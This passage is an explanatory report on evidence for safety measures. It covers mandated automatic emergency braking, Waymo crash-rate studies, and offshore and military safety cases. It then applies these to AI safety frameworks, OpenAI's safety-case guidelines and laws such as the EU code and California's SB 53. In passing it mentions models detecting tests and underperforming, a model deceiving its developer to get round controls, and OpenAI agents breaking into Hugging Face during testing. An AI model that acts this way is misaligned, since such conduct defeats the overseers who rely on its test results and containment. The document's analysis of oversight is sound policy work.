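In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to make the brakes compulsory, and the agency issued its rule in May 2024. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the rule requires much more than the pledge did. A car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association challenged the rule in court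 in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since the following month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency takes public comments and issues a final decision, although the title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound settled. NHTSA said the brakes on 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

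Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). That figure doesn't address NHTSA's objection, because it can include cars whose AEB is far too weak to meet the rule.

### How well the brakes work

Early studies could compare otherwise similar cars because automatic braking was an optional extra. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared crashes per insured year in 22 states between cars with and without the option, using only models that offered it. Automatic braking with a warning to the driver reduced rear-end crashes by 50% and those with injuries by 56%, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported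 rear-end crashes* (2016). A warning alone reduced them by 27% and 20%, respectively.

Insured years are a crude measure of exposure, since one car may travel three times as far as another. Mileage is better, but researchers seldom have it for individual cars. They often use a substitute, quasi-induced exposure, which counts a type of crash that the system should not affect. A car's automatic brakes can stop it from hitting the car in front, but should do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. The number of times a group of cars is hit from behind therefore roughly indicates how much those cars are on the road, and in what traffic.

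MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, checked this method against real mileage in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups, which MITRE linked to police reports from 16 states.

| | With automatic brakes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Times they hit a vehicle from behind | 6,104 | 5,213 |
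| Times another vehicle hit them from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Times they hit a vehicle, per 100 times they were hit | 24 | 50 |
| Times they hit a vehicle, per billion miles | 91 | 220 |

The raw reduction is 53% using the substitute for mileage, crashes in which the car was hit from behind, and 58% using mileage itself. After MITRE adjusted for differences such as model year and state, the reductions were 48% (95% range 44% to 51%) and 50% (47% to 53%). The substitute slightly understated the brakes' effect because cars with the brakes were also hit from behind about 6% less often per mile, which made them seem to have been driven less than they were.

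The largest study, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, drew on records of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. About 2.1 million of the vehicles had been in crashes relevant to the systems studied. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. Versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 9%.

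Self-selection could still exaggerate these results, because cautious drivers may be more willing to pay for the brakes and would hit fewer cars anyway. Adjusting for mileage or the substitute does not remove this bias, since cautious drivers may drive just as far and be hit just as often. But the estimated effect grew as the brakes became standard and drivers got them without choosing them. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction, although the few recent models without the brakes may differ from the rest in other ways.

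Carmakers also have some influence over MITRE's studies because they belong to the partnership that commissions them. NHTSA's *PARTS* explains that every participant has to agree before the partnership acts, so a carmaker could block a study that might embarrass it. However, the Transportation Department pays for the work, and the crashes come from police records. Cicchino reached nearly the same result with a different measure of exposure, so the evidence is strong that the brakes prevent about half of rear-end crashes.

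### Whether the pledge brought them sooner

The evidence that the pledge itself prevented crashes is much weaker. In 2016, NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could, and IIHS estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes by 2025. IIHS later raised its forecast to 42,000, partly because the brakes worked better than it had assumed. Both figures are forecasts, not counts of prevented crashes, and they depend on an assumption about how quickly carmakers would have fitted the brakes without the pledge.

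Nearly every carmaker signed the pledge, so there is no useful comparison group. Half of them met it about three years early, which suggests they had their own reasons to fit automatic brakes, such as competition or good safety ratings. Features outside the pledge also spread quickly. By model year 2023, 86% of new vehicles had lane-keeping assistance and 73% had blind-spot warnings, according to Collision Repair Mag, compared with more than 90% for automatic braking. This comparison is imperfect because lane-keeping often uses the same camera as automatic braking, so the pledge may have helped it spread too.

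The best evidence that the pledge worked comes from the companies that were late. In the last year before the deadline, General Motors increased the share of its lighter vehicles fitted with the brakes from 73% to 98%. Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche made similar jumps, and all four companies finished between 96% and 99%, just above the target. General Motors had fitted the brakes on only 6% of its heavier vehicles, which the pledge did not yet cover, though new technology tends to reach heavy trucks later anyway. Still, it is unlikely that all four companies caught up in the same year by coincidence.

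Under the pledge, carmakers fitted basic automatic emergency brakes before the law required any. NHTSA had thought it could bring in a rule in 2025 at the earliest, and the current deadline is 2029. Such delays are common. According to a congressional report cited in Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, by 2022 NHTSA had issued six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered from it between 2012 and 2015, all late.

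However, the pledge may have added to the delay by making a rule seem less urgent. If NHTSA had granted the advocates' petition in 2016, drivers might have had stronger brakes sooner. The pledge probably sped up adoption at the slowest companies, but nobody has shown that it did so by three years across the industry.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Driverless cars came onto American roads under voluntary federal safety guidance and any permits that states required. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. Before the cars had driven much, researchers asked how many miles they would have to drive to show that they were safe.

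RAND, an American research organisation, published an estimate in 2016. It asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a record of *n* miles without a death rules out rates above about 3/*n*, so

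3/*n* = 1.09/100,000,000

which gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even if nobody had died in a crash with one of its cars, that record would only have ruled out rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the 2022 human rate of 1.34. Researchers have therefore concentrated on less severe crashes, which are common enough to compare much sooner.

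### Waymo's crash rates

Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars over 7.1 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. According to the summary of their 2024 paper in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. In 2025, the team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

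Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also led to fewer insurance claims than human drivers in general, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Many of those drivers have old cars without automatic brakes, so the researchers also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

These percentages may look more precise than they are, because a safe fleet has few crashes to count. Suppose a benchmark predicts 25 injury claims and a fleet has two. The reduction is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99%. Even 56.7 million miles is too few for a useful comparison of deaths, since human drivers at the national rate would average fewer than one death over that distance.

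Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so comparing their crash rate with the national human rate can be misleading. The national rate includes fast rural roads that a city taxi may never use. To make the comparison fairer, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for the type of road, and the insurance study matched human drivers by postal code. These steps remove much of the problem, but two drivers in the same postal code can still use different streets at different times of day.

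Weather is harder to control for. Most of the miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare. Human drivers in those cities have the same mild weather, so the comparison is reasonable there unless the company keeps its cars off the road in storms. But it provides little evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

Under-reporting can bias the comparison either way. Human drivers never report many of their minor crashes to the police, while a driverless company must report even small ones to NHTSA. American police record about two crashes per million miles, but researchers who monitored human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco counted 65. City driving explains part of that gap, and the drivers' being mostly young men may explain some of it, but much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as a crash. Comparing a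 driverless company's complete list with human police reports would be unfair to the company.

Researchers can correct for this by raising the figure for human drivers, but too large a correction would make driverless cars look safer than they are. The injury reductions are large enough to allow for some error. Even if a correction had wrongly doubled the human injury rate, an apparent 80% reduction would still be a true reduction of 60%.

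Critics also have reason to worry because Waymo's employees wrote both the comparisons and *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), which sets out human crash rates to compare with. Journal reviewers checked the comparisons, but a company can still choose which results to submit.

A better safeguard is that the crash reports are compulsory and public, so outsiders can analyse them too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used the reports from every driverless company to compare their mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers. It found a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't measure how often cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Outsiders who want to calculate a crash rate still depend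 on the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. This doesn't show that other companies' cars do, or that the voluntary guidance made Waymo's cars safer, since the company might have built the same cars without it. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a formal voluntary programme for driverless vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The programme might have allowed a comparison of companies inside and outside it.

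### How much of this AI developers could copy

The car studies worked because researchers largely agreed on what counted as harm, knew roughly how much the cars had driven, and had many crashes to count and a baseline for comparison. AI developers could meet these conditions much more easily for common harms than for the severe ones that most frontier safety frameworks address.

| Condition | Cars | Common AI harms, such as sexualised images of real people | Severe AI harms, such as help with a biological attack |
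|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Crashes reported to police, injuries and deaths | Possible, but developers don't share one | Partial; thresholds differ between developers |
| Known exposure | Miles driven, or a substitute | Developers can count uses, but don't publish comparable figures | Total use is countable, but few uses carry this risk |
| Many events | Millions of crashes a year | Yes | No |
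| Benchmark | Human drivers, or cars without the system | Possible, such as the same product before a new safeguard | None |

For common harms, then, the main obstacle is that developers don't publish the data in a consistent form. They could also borrow the idea of a substitute for exposure. Suppose a developer adds a filter against sexualised images, and complaints about such images stay level over the next year. If complaints about something the filter can't affect, such as copied artwork, double in that time, use has probably grown and the filter may be working. The method would fail if the developer also made it easier to complain about artwork.

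More data of this kind would not settle whether frameworks prevent catastrophes, because a result for one kind of harm is an unreliable guide to another, as with pollution and accidents at chemical plants. People who make abusive images differ in skill and motive from people who might attempt a biological attack, and developers use different safeguards against each group.

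## Offshore oil and military aircraft: a safety case in place of outcome data

Explosions on oil platforms are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that a platform is safe, just as a clean record on severe AI harms is weak evidence that a developer's systems are safe. Since the early 1990s, Britain has required operators to produce a safety case for each offshore installation, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that they control its major hazards. Several AI developers have adopted the method, and OpenAI has proposed requiring something similar before its most advanced training runs continue.

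### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The other pump failed that evening. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Fuel leaked out and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist flames but not a blast, and gas from pipelines shared with other platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for rescue.

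A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen reported in 1990. Piper Alpha had been subject to rules and inspections, and a government inspector had visited only weeks before the explosion. But Cullen found the inspections too superficial to test whether the operator was managing its hazards. He recommended that operators demonstrate in writing that they were doing so, and that a stronger regulator examine these documents.

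Britain's nuclear industry had formally used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 extended the requirement to oil and gas platforms. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, but remains responsible for safety afterwards.

### From claim to revision

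A safety case begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, an operator might claim that if gas catches fire in the compressor area, everyone on the platform can shelter in the accommodation block for two hours and then evacuate.

The argument explains why the claim should be true. In this example, a firewall separates the shelter from the compressors, the air vents close when they detect smoke, and the crew can reach the lifeboats without passing the fire. The operator supplies evidence for each part, such as fire tests on the wall, maintenance records for the vents and times from evacuation drills. Many engineers draw the safety case as a diagram so that a reader can trace any claim to its evidence.

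The regulator's job is to challenge the case. An inspector might point out that an explosion could knock down the firewall before the fire starts, as happened on Piper Alpha. The fire tests, though accurate, would then be irrelevant, and the operator would have to strengthen the wall, move the shelter or withdraw the claim. If the operator later installed a second compressor, it would have to revise the case again, because a safety case is supposed to cover an installation from its design until its removal.

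### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator cannot remove every risk from an offshore gas platform, so British law requires it to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must adopt a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose an explosion that would kill 20 people has a one in 2,000 chance of happening each year, and a blast wall would cut that to one in 10,000. Over the 25 years that the platform will operate, the expected number of deaths prevented is

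20 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) × 25 = 0.2

If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall is worth £400,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would not build a £1 million wall. Under ALARP it would probably have to, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. It could probably refuse to build one that cost £20 million. The law sets no exact ratio, so operators and regulators have to argue about the cases in between.

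ALARP limits how much risk an operator may leave in place for convenience, but a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be high. British regulators therefore also treat some risks as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce them.

The test is harder to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Before applying ALARP, someone must therefore assign the harm a finite value or decide which probabilities are too small to count.

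### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. Modifications made decades earlier had created this danger, and a safety case that the Ministry of Defence had paid for should have found it.

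The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But the flying record was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 10,000 flights without a fire would rule out only fire rates above about one in 3,300 flights.

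The ministry had outsourced most of the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser, so each of the three organisations could believe that another had done the thinking. BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and another 30% or so "unclassified", yet presented its part as complete in autumn 2004, about two years before the fire. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. The ministry's own team had given the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and nobody senior read the result critically enough to notice what was missing.

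The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can have a complete set of documents and an independent adviser's endorsement and still miss a fatal hazard that nobody has analysed, though one disaster doesn't show that most safety cases are this bad. Writing the argument down did have an advantage, because the inquiry could see which hazards the contractor had left open and who had signed off the work.

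Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to encourage authors to look for danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected this idea. Some AI researchers have since proposed a different version, in which reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The 1992 regulations applied to every offshore installation in British waters, so there was no comparison group without safety cases. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that such disasters used to happen once in 3,000 installation-years and Britain has since run 200 installations for 30 years. If safety cases had no effect, we would expect two disasters in that time, but there would still be about a 14% chance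 of none.

Because a disaster prompted the regulations, Britain could expect a safer period afterwards whatever it did, like the employers who joined a safety programme after a bad year. The country also changed its offshore regulator at the same time, and operators fitted new emergency valves to their pipelines, which would have helped even without safety cases.

A comparison between countries is more informative. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The United States did not require safety cases at the time. But Norway, which accounts for much of Europe's offshore industry, relied on a system other than safety cases, and many offshore deaths come from falls and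 helicopter crashes, whereas safety cases mainly address explosions. The gap is a reason to think European regulation worked better, but it doesn't show that safety cases were responsible.

Other industries don't offer much more evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value "poor" and describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their judgment carries extra weight because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. They also point out that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only because it costs money that the company could have spent on other safety work, such as following a detailed technical standard.

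The most direct attempt to assess the method was a NASA-sponsored study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can address any important property, such as security. The researchers examined case studies and interviewed experts about seven claims that the method's supporters make. The verdicts below come from Winstead's (2025) summary in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*.

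| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, from history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True, but the formal notation can make them hard to read |
| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely well supported, especially for complex or novel systems |
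| They make certification more efficient | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

None of the seven claims is that assurance cases make accidents less frequent. The first comes closest, but it is almost circular, because a supporter can always say that an assurance case that failed was unsuitable. Most of the others are about how people organise their work. Better organisation may well prevent accidents, but the experts interviewed had experience producing assurance cases and could easily overrate them. Habli and colleagues add that the published literature the study drew on contained very little systematic measurement.

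Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases could make matters worse. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod team showed severe confirmation bias of this kind. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only when a system is finished, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger. One reply is that the regulator's job is to question the safety case, but this works only if the regulator has the time and skill to find what the operator missed. Another is that any safety activity could suffer from the same bias, including a developer's tests of its own model. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is evidence that safety cases do more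 good than harm.

### A worked example for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have published several templates, including one for an "inability" argument. A developer using this template argues that its model is safe to release because the model can't do serious damage, so the developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards would hold.

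Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help.

| Step | What the developer or reviewer writes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't break into such a network by itself | The next two steps |
| Argument | Real break-ins are at least as hard as the test tasks, so a model that fails the tasks would fail in reality | Expert judgement |
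| Evidence | The model failed all 60 attempts at the test tasks | Measurement |
| Challenge | An attacker could let the model try 100 times | Calculation |
| Revision | The developer runs more tests, narrows the claim or adds safeguards | The outcome of the challenge |

By the rule of three, 60 failures rule out success rates above about 5% on these tasks. At a true rate of 5%, a model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%). For the chance of any success in 100 attempts to stay below 5%, the rate must be no more than about one in 2,000. Showing that would take about 6,000 attempts with no successes. The challenge has therefore shown that 60 failures fall far short of establishing that the model can't do the tasks. The developer could close this gap by running more attempts, given enough computing power.

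More attempts would not strengthen the argument in the second row. The experts may have left out a type of attack that the model is good at. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. If the experts are only 80% sure that the tasks are a fair substitute for real break-ins, more failed attempts will not reduce that doubt. There is also no agreed way to arrive at the 80%. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) note that researchers have devised many methods for assessing confidence in an assurance case, but that little is known about how practitioners use them.

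The claim in the example also applies only to this model with the tools that testers gave it. If someone later connected the model to better software or trained it further, the developer would have to make the argument again.

### The complaint from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In one published template they cite, the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The equivalent in the worked example would be to delete the second row, where a critical reader should spend most of her time.

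Feakins and colleagues mainly object that many AI safety cases concern only the decision to release a model. These cases rely on tests that found nothing alarming. Engineers also test aircraft engines before release, but they trust the engines largely because of choices made throughout design and manufacture. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before training and to record, for example, how they handled dangerous biological information in the training data. Developers would then continue the case through release and monitoring until they retired the model.

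The comparison with engines is imperfect because engineers can predict fairly well how a thicker fan blade will behave, while developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. A full account of the training decisions might therefore add less confidence than an account of design decisions would for an engine, and the safety case would still depend heavily on tests of the finished model. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, which a safety case that considered only release would not have covered, however good its tests were.

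Feakins and colleagues also object to narrow definitions of harm. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It isn't clear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal would count as a hazard before the damage became that large. A developer can reasonably focus on catastrophes, but it shouldn't call the result a general safety case.

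Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk, and that Greenblatt is describing what engineers call "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision already made.

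AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to other industries. Feakins and colleagues are right that this justification fails if the methods don't carry over, but it also depends on the methods having worked in those industries. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both this critique and the earlier paper that called the evidence for safety cases poor. Following established practice more closely would probably make an AI developer's reasoning easier to check, but nobody has shown how much it would reduce the risk.

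### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of the aviation or nuclear industries.

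The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block a training run. They should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter and that investigators can later trust. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

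*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a safety case would be challenged at OpenAI. A colleague of the people who wrote the case would write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom could veto the training run. If someone later found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

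The dissent report is a sensible answer to Leveson's objection, and it closely resembles the risk case that Britain's defence ministry rejected. It also gives someone the job of reading the case critically, which nobody did well for the Nimrod. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, and every week of delay hurts the company commercially. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case. On a British platform, production cannot go ahead unless an outside regulator accepts the operator's case.

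The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. This is OpenAI's own account, and to judge whether the cases influence decisions, outsiders would need to see some of the dissent reports, the training teams' replies, and a count of the runs that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped.

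OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman soon proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. They didn't specify who would enforce this. They also suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would need a measure it could reproduce to determine which developers had to submit a safety case.

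## What AI rules and auditors now ask developers to show

Most of the main laws, standards and pledges on frontier AI require developers to publish their safety frameworks, test their models or report serious incidents, but none requires them to show that the frameworks reduce harm. The required evidence documents the early steps between adopting a framework and reducing harm, and only occasionally the later ones.

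| Rule or pledge | What developers have to show | Who checks | Links it documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Test results, reasons for accepting the risk, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Carrying out the framework, and partly whether safeguards lower the hazard |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published framework, a report on each new model, certain incidents | The state's emergency office and attorney general | Adoption and compliance, and some severe harms if they happen |
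| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Internal controls and outside evaluation | Outside evaluators and a board committee | Adoption, and perhaps whether staff carry it out |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Nothing specific | Nobody | Adoption |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way.

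The code's safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

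The tests have to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if its result is correct for the test itself, and externally valid if the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if another team with the same data, code and settings would get a consistent result. A test can meet one standard and fail another. If a model saw the answers during training, a second team could reproduce its score exactly, but the score would still be wrong. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the result may be reproducible but a poor guide to ordinary use. External validity is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can check a bioweapons test against real attacks.

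A signatory can do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". This is a model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code appeared, and that the company has no good reason to think unacceptably risky. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk.

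The rule saves effort on minor updates, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. An older model can qualify largely because nothing has gone badly wrong with it, and a year or two without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Because the rule compares one model with another, it also doesn't show what the same company would have done without a framework.

Signatories to the code review their framework at least once a year while they have a model on the market, which is the closest the code comes to testing the framework itself. They assess whether they followed the framework and whether its measures are appropriate to the risk. A company could answer the second question with data on harm before and after it adopted a measure, but the code doesn't require this, and a reasoned argument that the measures look suitable would probably be enough.

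### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The requirement covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change.

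The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in this group. Companies also have a new reason to write vague commitments, because missing them can now break the law. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which arose under this law, OpenAI and a watchdog group read the same clause differently.

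California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, whereas the EU code has signatories report a serious security breach even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met other conditions, such as those for deception.

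The law therefore leaves out most near misses, from which the nuclear industry learns a great deal. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it. But nobody can calculate an incident rate from these without knowing how much people use the models, which the law doesn't require developers to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind the law. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about risks and how well the practices work. Ziosi and her co-authors hope this approach will ease the "evidence dilemma" by producing information that later laws can use.

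The report also describes what California still has to decide, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. These decisions affect what anyone could learn from the law. If one company's framework runs to 40 specific pages and another's to four vague ones, "complied with its framework" means something different for each. The report also calls on California to strengthen its evaluators, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

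Ziosi and her co-authors call the law an experiment that can give federal policymakers real-world evidence. The law could produce good evidence about risks and about what companies do. But there is no comparison group for testing whether it reduces harm, because every developer above the threshold came under it on the same day.

New York and Illinois have adopted laws modelled on California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois adds audits from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, the audits will document only compliance.

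### What readers can learn from a published test

A company can meet a duty to publish test results and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers these three because they were among the most detailed available, so its results probably overstate how well the industry reports its tests.

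The three researchers scored the companies' reports using STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped to write. Its checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The items include how many questions a test had, who graded the answers, which safeguards were running, how human experts did, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. For most tests, two researchers scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited each company's safety team to object.

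Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 items in full or in part, but no single report came close to that. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 items for any one test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.

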